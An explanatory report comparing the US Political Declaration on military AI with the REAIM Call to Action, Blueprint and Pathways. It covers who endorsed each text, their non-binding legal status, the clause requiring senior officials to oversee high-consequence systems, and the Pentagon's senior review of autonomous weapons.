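# Senior officials and command in international declarations on military AI

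## The declarations and who endorsed them

Since February 2023, dozens of governments have endorsed international texts on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. None of these texts is a treaty or creates legal duties. The United States wrote the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, or Political Declaration for short. The other three came from summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, 2026).

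Most of what governments agreed to concerns testing, training, legal review and sharing experience. A smaller part concerns who supervises a military AI system, who is accountable for what it does, and who can switch it off. The four texts differ on these points more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Military AI and the people in charge of it

The texts cover much more than autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary on the Declaration, explain that its term "military AI capabilities" includes weapons, software that helps commanders decide, tools that collect and combine intelligence, and systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Both work for the US defense establishment, and Steene helped develop the Declaration, so their reading is close to official. REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) opens with a similarly wide list, from command and control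 to training and logistics. It then highlights a few "high impact" applications, including AI-enabled weapons, decision support in combat, and cyber operations.

The Political Declaration defines AI as machines' ability to do work that would normally take human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it. None of the three REAIM texts defines AI.

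The words "development", "deployment" and "use" appear in all four texts, again without definitions. In their ordinary sense, development means building a system, deployment means putting it into service, and use means employing it in an operation. REAIM's Pathways to Action has a longer sequence, from planning and design to decommissioning.

An army might want software to plan routes for its supply convoys. Engineers write and test the program (development), the army installs it at a transport battalion (deployment), and a lieutenant runs it to choose a road for twenty trucks (use). Different people hold different powers over this process. A defense ministry official *oversees* the program by following the project, reading the test reports and questioning them. A general *authorizes* its deployment by signing an approval, without which the battalion may not receive the software. Authorizing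 its use would be a separate permission. For instance, the army might require the brigade's operations officer to agree before anyone relies on the program near the front line. The battalion commander *commands* by ordering the trucks to leave.

One person may hold all of these powers, but holding one does not imply holding the others. The ministry official cannot send the trucks anywhere, and the battalion commander may have had no say in whether the software was good enough to issue. Development, deployment and use are also distinct stages. Steene and Jenks point out that the Declaration's clause on senior officials refers to development and deployment, while other paragraphs deal with use.

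### The Hague, February 2023

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defense ministries organized it, with South Korea as co-host, and about 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), the participants issued a joint Call to Action to put the responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda. The hosts also announced a Global Commission of experts to clarify, among other things, how to define AI in the military domain.

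The Government of the Netherlands' official list (2023) has 57 endorsers, including the United States and China. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia joined; the organizers had not invited Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are not on the list.

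On the summit's last day, the US State Department unveiled the first version of the Political Declaration. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, judges that this probably surprised the summit's conveners. The journal note traces the Declaration's substance to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 and a similar set of NATO principles. The United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which a clear majority of states in the relevant UN talks favored. It offered instead a list of good practices that would let militaries keep developing AI with precautions. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a treaty, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

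The February text contained twelve guidelines, which the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. At the end of October 2023, the journal note still reported no announced endorsers. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that no other nation publicly signed on to the February version.

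### The November text of the Political Declaration

The United States therefore revised its text, because the February version had drawn limited support, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One of the main changes was to remove a guideline on nuclear weapons, which had made some states reluctant. The November text has ten measures, lettered A to J, and is the version that other states have endorsed. The nuclear guideline still circulates in articles written early in 2023, so anyone who quotes the Declaration needs to check which version the quotation comes from.

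Endorsements came quickly after that. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states, as Steene and Jenks report. When the State Department presented the Declaration on 13 November, Wang, of the *South China Morning Post*, counted 45 countries that had joined the United States. A Defense Department news item on the Joint Base San Antonio website gave a total of 47 on 22 November. By the time the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting, in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, there were 54, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). In October 2024 the US deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, spoke of "almost 60 nations", according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). Palayer and Bruun put the number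 at 58 at the end of December 2024, which seems to be the last published count. Wang's count excludes the United States, so small differences between reports mean little.

More than half of the states that had endorsed the declaration by March 2024 were European, but CNAS also lists Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Ukraine, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand were among those that endorsed it later. Israel did so despite having stayed out of the Call to Action. China has never been among the reported endorsers.

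### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defense ministries organized the second REAIM summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Representatives of more than 90 states attended its ministerial meeting. The summit's outcome document was the twenty-paragraph Blueprint for Action, which the hosts presented as a roadmap for setting norms. The Blueprint lists principles, including that humans remain responsible and accountable for what AI applications do, whereas the Call to Action had been mostly an appeal for more discussion and research.

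South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states supported the document. Palayer and Bruun give 63 without explaining the difference; late endorsements are the most likely reason. The United States was among the supporters. China sent representatives but declined to endorse the document, as Carnegie Council (2024) noted. India and Israel also declined. Russia was again not invited.

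### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit, delayed from 2025, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit's Pathways to Action was meant to turn the principles from The Hague and Seoul into practice, so it is more specific than its predecessors, with separate recommendations for the national level, cooperation between states, and relations with industry.

It also drew less support. Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. About 41 percent therefore signed, compared with roughly two thirds in Seoul. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, put the figure at 40. A later list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), on the website of the host, Spain's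 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names.

Neither the United States nor China is on that list. As the RSIS commentary observes, this makes the Pathways the only REAIM document without either of the two powers. China had endorsed the Call to Action alone; the United States had endorsed both earlier documents. (The Reuters report is misleading here, since it describes the endorsers at the first two summits as "excluding China", while China's name is plainly on the Dutch list from 2023.)

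Countries other than the two great powers also dropped out. Only 33 of the 57 names on the Dutch list recur on the Spanish one. Twelve newcomers, including Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya and the Philippines, partly offset the losses. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are among those missing. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states is weak evidence at best for the explanation about Washington. They rely heavily on the United States for their defense, but Finland and Norway, which also border Russia and depend on the same alliance, did sign.

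In February 2026 the RSIS commentary found no sign of a fourth summit, and part of the discussion has since moved to the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM series, also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) recounts the first informal exchanges under UN auspices, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution that provides for further dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. But SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) reports that states still have not agreed, in any of these forums, on what policy outcome they want. The four texts remain the closest thing to a common position on who should be in charge of military AI.

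### Where the four texts differ

Only the Political Declaration uses the phrase "senior officials". It is also the only text to mention deactivation, the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the four texts contains a rule on who must authorize the use of military AI.

A few passages come close enough to cause confusion. The Pathways encourage states to designate a national focal point, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent", but this officer coordinates within government and cooperates abroad, and need not be senior. The Pathways also mention decommissioning, which means retiring a system at the end of its service life, not shutting one down because it has gone wrong. The Blueprint uses the words "command and control", but only for an activity that AI might transform. Paragraph G of the Political Declaration concerns the training of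 personnel who "approve the use" of military AI. The Declaration evidently assumes that somebody gives such approval, and leaves each state to decide who.

| Text | Senior officials | Chain of command | Deactivation | Human control over nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
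| Call to Action, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |

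## What a state takes on when it endorses

Endorsing one of these texts is a political act. A government that breaks its commitments may lose standing with other endorsing governments, but they cannot take it to court over the text itself. How much it has promised depends largely on the verbs, which vary between and within the four texts.

### Should, will and invite

Each of the ten measures in the Political Declaration opens with the words "States should". The sentence introducing them is weaker still, because in it the endorsing states only "believe" that the measures should be implemented. Alone, this wording would express only a shared opinion about good practice. But the list is followed by six firmer undertakings, which set out what endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI; make their commitment public and release "appropriate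 information" about implementation; support other efforts of this kind; continue discussions with one another; refine the measures; and promote them to the rest of the world.

The word "will" turns the ten recommendations into promises, but a state has more leeway in keeping those that are loosely worded. Under paragraph C, a state promises to ensure that senior officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee certain systems, but the state itself judges what is effective and appropriate. It also judges which information is appropriate to release. Under part of paragraph B, it need only "consider" how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Still, Steene and Jenks read paragraph A as requiring real work, because a government has to get its military organizations to adopt the measures in practice.

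The strongest verb in the Declaration is "must", and it appears only where states already have a legal duty: military use of AI "must" comply with applicable international law. REAIM's Blueprint uses the word in the same way. None of the four texts contains "shall", the usual verb of obligation in treaties.

The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) has 25 paragraphs, in which the endorsers mostly "recognise", "acknowledge", "stress" and "invite". The firmest wording on human responsibility is in paragraph 6, where the endorsers promise to try ("we will work to ensure") to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI.

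The Blueprint is worded indirectly. Its endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to affirm, stress, acknowledge and, in three places, "commit". All three commitments are to discussion, dialogue or capacity-building. The principle that humans remain responsible for military AI is on a list that stakeholders are asked only to "acknowledge".

REAIM's Pathways uses firmer verbs, such as "ensure", "conduct" and "maintain", for concrete tasks like legal reviews and audit trails. But it introduces all of them with the same kind of phrase, "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable". Some of the tasks are also weakly worded, with stakeholders asked to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the delineation of clear chains of command.

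The REAIM texts also address companies, universities and civil society. The Call to Action asks the private sector to share good practices and academics to propose methods, and anyone may join it. Under the Blueprint, states "join" and everyone else may "support and associate with" the document. The Pathways presumably needed the words "as applicable" because some of its measures, such as legal reviews of weapons, are not something a university can carry out. Because the texts are open to everyone, they are a poor basis for holding any one government to account.

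| Text | Addressed to | Typical verbs | Firmest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | States | should | Endorsing states "will" implement the ten measures |
| Call to Action, 2023 | Governments, companies, researchers and others | recognise, acknowledge, stress, invite | To "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | All stakeholders | affirm, recognize, stress, acknowledge, encourage | An invitation to "commit" to dialogue and capacity-building |
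| Pathways to Action, 2026 | All stakeholders, "as applicable" | ensure, conduct, promote, consider, encourage | None beyond the invitation |

### Why the texts are not treaties

Steene and Jenks report the US position that the Declaration consists of "non-legally binding guidelines" and neither changes the existing legal obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones. The text that states endorsed contains no such statement, and neither do the three REAIM documents, so their legal status has to be inferred from other evidence.

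International lawyers decide whether a text is binding by looking at what the participants intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and clarifies international law, has been working on how to identify that intention since 2023 (International Law Commission, *Non-legally binding international agreements*, 2025). By June 2026, its drafting committee had agreed on five draft conclusions. Under these, as the committee's chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), a clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the intention. Without an express indication, a reader has to weigh the other evidence as a whole, including the circumstances in which states adopted the text and their conduct afterwards. A label such as "memorandum of understanding" is not enough to determine whether the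 text is binding.

Vague wording does not determine whether a declaration is legally binding. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that treaties that are unquestionably binding can also be imprecise. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, held that an obligation merely to consult or cooperate can be a legal one, and that violating it has the same consequences as violating any other legal obligation. The Institut distinguished such obligations from commitments that states intend to be binding "solely at the political level".

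The evidence indicates that the Political Declaration is a political commitment rather than a treaty. It has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, and its sponsor did not want a treaty on autonomous weapons either. However, Fife notes that states joining an agreement later may not share the intentions of those that negotiated it. Many of the Declaration's endorsers joined later, but there is no sign that any of them thought they were joining a treaty.

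Drafters can include a legal duty in an otherwise political text. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, gives the example of the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, which addresses piracy and other crimes at sea. The amendment is expressly non-binding except for one provision on consultations. The texts on military AI contain no such exception.

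### Could a public pledge bind a state anyway?

A state can also bind itself through public statements, without any agreement. The leading authority is a pair of 1974 judgments, the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. Between June and October of that year, the French president and several ministers announced that such tests would end, in a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech at the United Nations. The International Court of Justice held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France.

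The International Law Commission (2006) turned the reasoning of these and later cases into ten Guiding Principles. A declaration can create a legal obligation if a state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound. The speaker must have authority to commit the state, and the terms must be clear and specific. The declaration's legal effect also depends on the circumstances and how other states reacted. If the scope of an obligation is in doubt, it should be read narrowly.

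Suppose a state endorses the Political Declaration and then issues AI targeting software to its artillery, although no senior official oversaw the project. A neighboring state, also an endorser, argues that this breaks a legal promise.

The neighbor would have little trouble showing that the declaration was public. Endorsements are public by design, the Guiding Principles allow a declaration to be addressed to the whole international community, and a declaration may be spoken or written. The neighbor could probably also show that the person who made the endorsement had the authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office. The Court accepted in 2006 that other ministers and certain officials may also commit their state within their own fields if it has authorized them. A defense minister's endorsement could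 therefore meet the authority requirement, depending on that minister's powers.

The requirement of clear and specific terms is much harder to meet. France had said that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and anyone with the right instruments could tell whether it had. The neighbor would have to show that the targeting software was a "high-consequence" application, a term that the Declaration leaves undefined. It would then have to show that any supervision was not effective and appropriate, or that the supervisors were not senior. A court that reads such a promise narrowly would let the state that made it decide most of these questions.

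The will to be bound is even harder to show. The neighbor could point to the word "will" in the final undertakings, but the state would reply that it endorsed a text its sponsor had described as non-binding. It could add that governments wanting a legal commitment on autonomous weapons were asking for a treaty elsewhere. The state's position would be supported by the fact that both the Declaration's defenders and its critics have treated it as non-binding.

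This outcome has a military precedent. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made statements about their nuclear weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons doubted that these statements were binding, and the International Law Commission later remarked that the content of the statements confirmed those doubts.

So the neighbor's claim would almost certainly fail. A claim under a REAIM text would be weaker still, since an invitation to "acknowledge" a principle is hardly a promise. But the result could change if a state went further on its own. The Court considered a series of French statements together, though none might have been enough alone. If a defense minister repeatedly assured neighboring states that no AI targeting system would enter service without the minister's signature, the state would come much closer to a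 binding commitment. If that commitment were binding, the state could not revoke it arbitrarily, particularly if others had relied on it.

### Indirect legal effects

A text that creates no obligations may still have other legal effects. The International Law Commission's draft definition covers agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. According to Fife, the committee chose the qualifier because these agreements can have other legal consequences. The Commission has yet to work out what those are. When its 2026 session ended on 30 July (International Law Commission 2026), they were still to be covered in a later report.

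It is also uncertain whether all four texts would fall within the Commission's topic. The definition covers written agreements between states or international organizations, and the project concerns documents that contain commitments. The Political Declaration appears to qualify, but the Call to Action is more doubtful because it mostly states views and is open to companies. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, would exclude purely political declarations (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, 2026).

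Endorsement could most immediately affect how judges interpret treaties. They consider how a treaty's parties have applied it since it was concluded, and some members of the Commission stressed that a non-binding agreement can count as part of that practice. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, obliges its parties to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful. As RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) observes, the Protocol does not specify how, and AI software is harder to assess than a missile. Three of the four texts encourage legal reviews. If the parties to the Protocol consistently reviewed AI systems and cited these texts, a court might conclude that the old obligation covers those systems. This argument is limited because many parties to the Protocol have endorsed none of the texts and the United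 States never ratified the Protocol. It is harder to think of a treaty provision that the clause on senior officials would help to interpret.

Over a longer period, a text may contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. The International Law Commission describes a case in which this happened quickly. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed US rights over the continental shelf, the seabed off the American coast. Other states made similar claims, and by 1958 the doctrine was in a treaty. The International Court of Justice later called the proclamation a starting point of the law on the subject. The comparison with the Political Declaration, also an American text, is weak. Truman claimed a right that other coastal states had good reason to claim too, whereas the Declaration is about restraint and its sponsor denies that it creates legal obligations.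 A state that follows the Declaration therefore gives little evidence that it believes the law requires it to do so.

Good faith is the least settled of these matters. The Guiding Principles recognize that states may come to rely on one another's conduct, and that it can be difficult to tell whether a legal effect comes from a promise or from the expectations it raised. An endorser might say that it shared sensitive information because it trusted another state's pledge, but it would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely, as a matter of law, on a text that came with a notice that it was not legally binding. Oyarzábal, who once defended non-binding agreements as free of legal consequences, now concedes that they can have some. Oyarzábal agrees that the Commission should address good faith when states conclude such agreements, but does not want it to examine whether treaty rules on amendment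 or termination might apply by analogy, because that could blur the line between treaties and non-binding agreements.

Domestic law may matter more than any of this. Fife's committee limited its definition to effects "under international law" because a non-binding agreement can still have binding effects inside a state. If a defense ministry writes paragraph C into its regulations, its officials must follow it like any other regulation, and their superiors can enforce it even though foreign governments cannot.

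### What the texts leave out

The Political Declaration gives states no way to check what other states are doing. Paragraph F concerns systems that personnel can audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that this means a state's own defense personnel. In the Blueprint and the Pathways, "verification" mostly refers to engineers confirming that a system meets its requirements, whereas in arms control it means finding out whether another country is meeting its commitments. The nearest thing to an inspection is a suggestion in REAIM's Pathways that stakeholders explore visits "related to facilities or centres of excellence", where feasible and consistent with national security.

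An endorser that suspects another of ignoring the Declaration can raise the matter in the discussions that all endorsers have promised to continue, but nobody there can rule on it, and no separate body hears complaints.

The texts also lack a withdrawal procedure. Since endorsement creates no legal obligation, a state can withdraw at any time without telling anyone. A list of the Declaration's endorsers therefore does not show whether any have since left. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires 90 days' notice from a state that wants to leave. The Declaration also permits endorsing states to "establish additional measures", but it contains no voting rule and does not specify whether a new measure would apply to an endorser that opposed it.

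### A pledge now or a treaty later

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) criticized the February text on these grounds the day the United States unveiled it. Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the association, called the principles commendable but "not readily enforceable". He said any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to be following them and then "violate them with impunity". The association wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to guarantee human control over decisions to use lethal force. The November text has different measures but the same legal form, so Klare's objection applies equally to it.

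Defenders of the soft approach do not really dispute this, but they argue that the alternative is not available. RSIS warned that a binding agreement might not come soon, or at all, and that in the meantime much would depend on norms that discourage bad behavior. In Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research says that moving "too fast, too soon" would risk driving many countries away.

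The record on treaties gives them some support. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a treaty there, and the United States has not been the only opponent. In July 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding instrument by 2026, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The talks were still going on when the REAIM states met in February 2026. Campaigners answer that supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions moved their negotiations to separate conferences and got their treaties. The United States has joined neither treaty, however. States may have to choose between a binding text that the leading military power does not join and a weak one that it does.

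The claim that soft texts attract states holds only up to a point, because states evidently worry about what a text contains as well as whether it binds them. States endorsed the Declaration only after the nuclear guideline was removed, and the Pathways, which were more specific but equally non-binding, lost support. Roughly thirty of the governments at the summit did not endorse even the Blueprint, whose principles the Carnegie Council article calls the "lowest common denominator".

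Soft rules are also said to change practice sooner. The same article draws on experience with drone warfare to suggest that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better than law. This is plausible, but rules of engagement are a strange example of soft rules, because soldiers follow them as orders and can be punished if they do not. The example supports putting the Declaration's measures into national military rules, as paragraph A requires, but does little to show that endorsement alone makes a difference. RSIS, although sympathetic to the Blueprint, complained that it came without guidance on implementation, institutions or money.

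The Stop Killer Robots campaign makes a harsher charge, that the Declaration was an attempt to undermine the effort to get a treaty. The Declaration's wording leaves room for a treaty, since it is not mainly about autonomous weapons and is expressly "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. The Arms Control Association listed New Zealand and Spain among the states that had proposed treaty negotiations. New Zealand later endorsed the Declaration, and Spain hosted a REAIM summit, so supporting a treaty did not stop either state from engaging with softer texts. It is harder to tell whether the softer texts have drawn effort away from the treaty talks.

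On the question of who is in charge of military AI, paragraph C's lack of legal force may be a smaller problem than the discretion it leaves to governments. If states copied the paragraph word for word into a treaty, a court could ask whether a government had tried in good faith to have senior officials oversee its high-consequence systems. But the government would still choose the officials, decide which systems counted, and have wide latitude to define oversight.

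## Oversight by senior officials

Under Paragraph C of the Political Declaration, which is one sentence long, states should ensure that senior officials oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications". The four texts' requirements for senior officials depend on how one reads that sentence.

### The wording of Paragraph C

"Ensure" is one of the Declaration's firmer verbs. Seven of the ten measures use it to introduce what states should do, whereas on unintended bias, for example, states need only "take proactive steps". Ensuring oversight means making it happen. If no senior official ever looked at a targeting program, a circular telling people to do so would not excuse the government. The government may still choose the means, such as a law, a ministerial order or a standing committee.

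The Declaration does not define "senior officials". The measures on care, auditing and training refer to "personnel", so "officials" presumably means more senior people. A state can choose ministers, civil servants or generals, and any number of them. The officials do not have to be independent of the program they oversee. The head of a drone program may well be senior enough to qualify, and would then oversee their own work. This is probably a bigger gap than the lack of a specified rank, because an official whose career depends on delivering a weapon on time has a reason not to question its test results.

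The duty to "oversee" does not give the officials a veto or require them to review anything at a set time, but they must oversee "effectively and appropriately". Oversight can hardly be effective if the officials never see the test reports or have no way of changing the program. "Appropriately" makes the duty less demanding, since it lets a state give some systems less attention than others. In the measures on testing and safeguards, Steene and Jenks read "appropriate" as calling for stricter precautions where a failure would do more damage. They do not apply this reading to oversight by senior officials, but it seems natural there too.

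In military English, "deployment" can mean putting a system into service or sending forces somewhere. A country that sends a brigade abroad with AI-guided missiles it has owned for years deploys them only in the second sense. If Paragraph C included that sense, senior officials would also have to oversee sending such missiles to a war zone. More likely, the word covers only putting a system into service, because Steene and Jenks illustrate the clause with American reviews that take place before development and before a weapon enters service.

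"High-consequence" describes a system's application, meaning how an armed force uses it. A program that recognizes vehicles in photographs is harmless when it counts trucks in a depot but dangerous when it picks artillery targets. A system can therefore become high-consequence without any change to its code, and the Declaration does not specify who has to notice when this happens. In practice, a program manager or staff officer may decide that a system falls below the threshold, and senior officials may then never hear of it.

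### What changed after February

The February text, as Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced it, had a similar guideline. The United States made three changes before other states endorsed the Declaration.

| Element | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of oversight | Not specified | "effectively and appropriately" |
| Systems covered | "all" capabilities with high-consequence applications | capabilities with high-consequence applications |
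| Example | "weapon systems" | "such weapon systems" |

Of the added words, only "effectively" makes the clause stricter. It rules out oversight in name only, which could have met the guideline under the February text. "Appropriately" loosens the clause somewhat.

The removal of "all" in November matters less than it may seem, because "military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications" still covers the whole class on an ordinary reading. However, a government that left a few such systems to junior staff would plainly have breached the February wording. Under the November wording, it could reply that its senior officials oversee high-consequence AI in general and that lighter supervision was appropriate for those few systems.

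The word "such" has nothing to refer to, because the text mentions no weapon systems in the introduction, in paragraphs A and B, or earlier in Paragraph C. It may be an editing slip. Paragraph E has the phrase "weapon systems incorporating such capabilities", and a drafter may have meant to write something similar here, in which case the example means weapons that contain AI. But "such" could also limit the example to weapons that are themselves high-consequence. The February text gave weapon systems as an example of high-consequence AI without this qualifier. A state that relied on the narrower reading of the November text could argue that an AI-controlled gun for shooting down small drones is not "such" a weapon system, and that no senior official needs to oversee it.

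### Oversight or review

Paragraph C seems to omit "use" deliberately, because Steene and Jenks, whose reading is close to official, say three other measures cover use: Paragraph B on legal compliance, Paragraph E on appropriate care, and Paragraph G on training. All three regulate how people use military AI, but none determines who may decide to use it. Steene and Jenks describe the people in Paragraph G simply as "operators and/or commanders".

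Steene and Jenks also read the clause as requiring more than a defense ministry's ordinary hierarchy. Senior officials have to go "beyond general oversight of the defense establishment" and follow the development and deployment of AI in particular. Every defense minister is already responsible for everything in the ministry, including its AI. If that were enough, every endorsing state would have complied with Paragraph C without doing anything. On this reading, a state needs an arrangement under which identifiable officials examine identifiable systems.

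In the State Department's own summary, which the commentary quotes, high-consequence applications undergo "senior-level review" rather than oversight. In a review, officials examine a submission and reach a conclusion, while oversight can go on for years without producing one. The summary is therefore more demanding in one respect, since a government can show that a review took place on a certain day. It also omits the clause's limit to development and deployment, so someone who read only the summary might think senior officials have to review military AI in use. However, states endorsed the clause, not the summary, and neither requires the officials to approve anything.

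### The American senior review

The practice that Steene and Jenks cite as an example does require approval. It comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can act without an operator. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department unveiled the February text. The two texts have similar wording. A news item on the reissue, ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), describes the requirement as "a review by senior officials prior to the development and deployment" of certain autonomous weapons. Paragraph C probably derives from this policy, but it uses "oversee" instead of "review" and omits "prior to".

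The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. The directive calls an autonomous weapon *operator-supervised* if it is designed to let the operator intervene and stop it. With some exceptions, autonomous weapons must pass two reviews, each by three officials.

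A weapon needs the approval of all three designated officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US armed forces. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Formal development begins at what Pentagon procurement rules call Milestone B or, in smaller programs, after the preliminary design review. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments.

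Senior officials apply seven criteria at each of two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. At the first, they mostly examine a design and plans. They have to verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets and guards against failure and tampering, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they need proof that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and controls they can understand. The criteria also cover how the weapon ends an attack.

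If a modified version of an approved weapon differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face, the officials must repeat both reviews. A working group of staff from across the Pentagon supports the officials and, on request, advises program offices on whether a weapon needs review.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. The largest group is probably semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode, which includes many guided missiles. The other three are exempt only when used against "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. They are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles; and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force,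 such as jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory might count as protecting the drone. Kallenborn's example was a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them without any senior official having approved the weapon. Requiring an operator to supervise the weapon reduces this problem, but only slightly if the operator is also watching a dozen others.

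The review does not cover science and technology work, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, explained in January 2023. Laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments all come before the first point of review, and at the time even the most advanced American programs for autonomous aircraft and ships were still at that stage. In cases of "urgent military need," the Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the review at the request of any of the officials who would otherwise conduct it.

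Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". Urgent need is most likely to arise in war, when an untested autonomous weapon is also most likely to encounter civilians. Still, the decision to grant a waiver rests with the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, so a state with the same rule could claim that a senior official had been involved even in a waived case. But signing a waiver may not amount to "effective" oversight, because it skips the examination that makes oversight effective.

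### What is known about the review in practice

In 2019, seven years after the review was created, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The publication said this was possibly because no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or because the deputy secretary had waived it for those that did. Horowitz's remark suggests a third possible explanation, that the most autonomous weapons had not yet left the laboratory stage.

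Since then the Pentagon has disclosed less. When campaigners asked in January 2023 how it had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. A June 2026 DefenseScoop article, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the review. So nobody outside the government knows how many weapons the reviewing officials have examined, or whether they have ever refused one.

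According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report to them every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. An act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. These rules let legislators check whether the review happens, but the other states that endorsed the Declaration still largely have to take the American example on trust.

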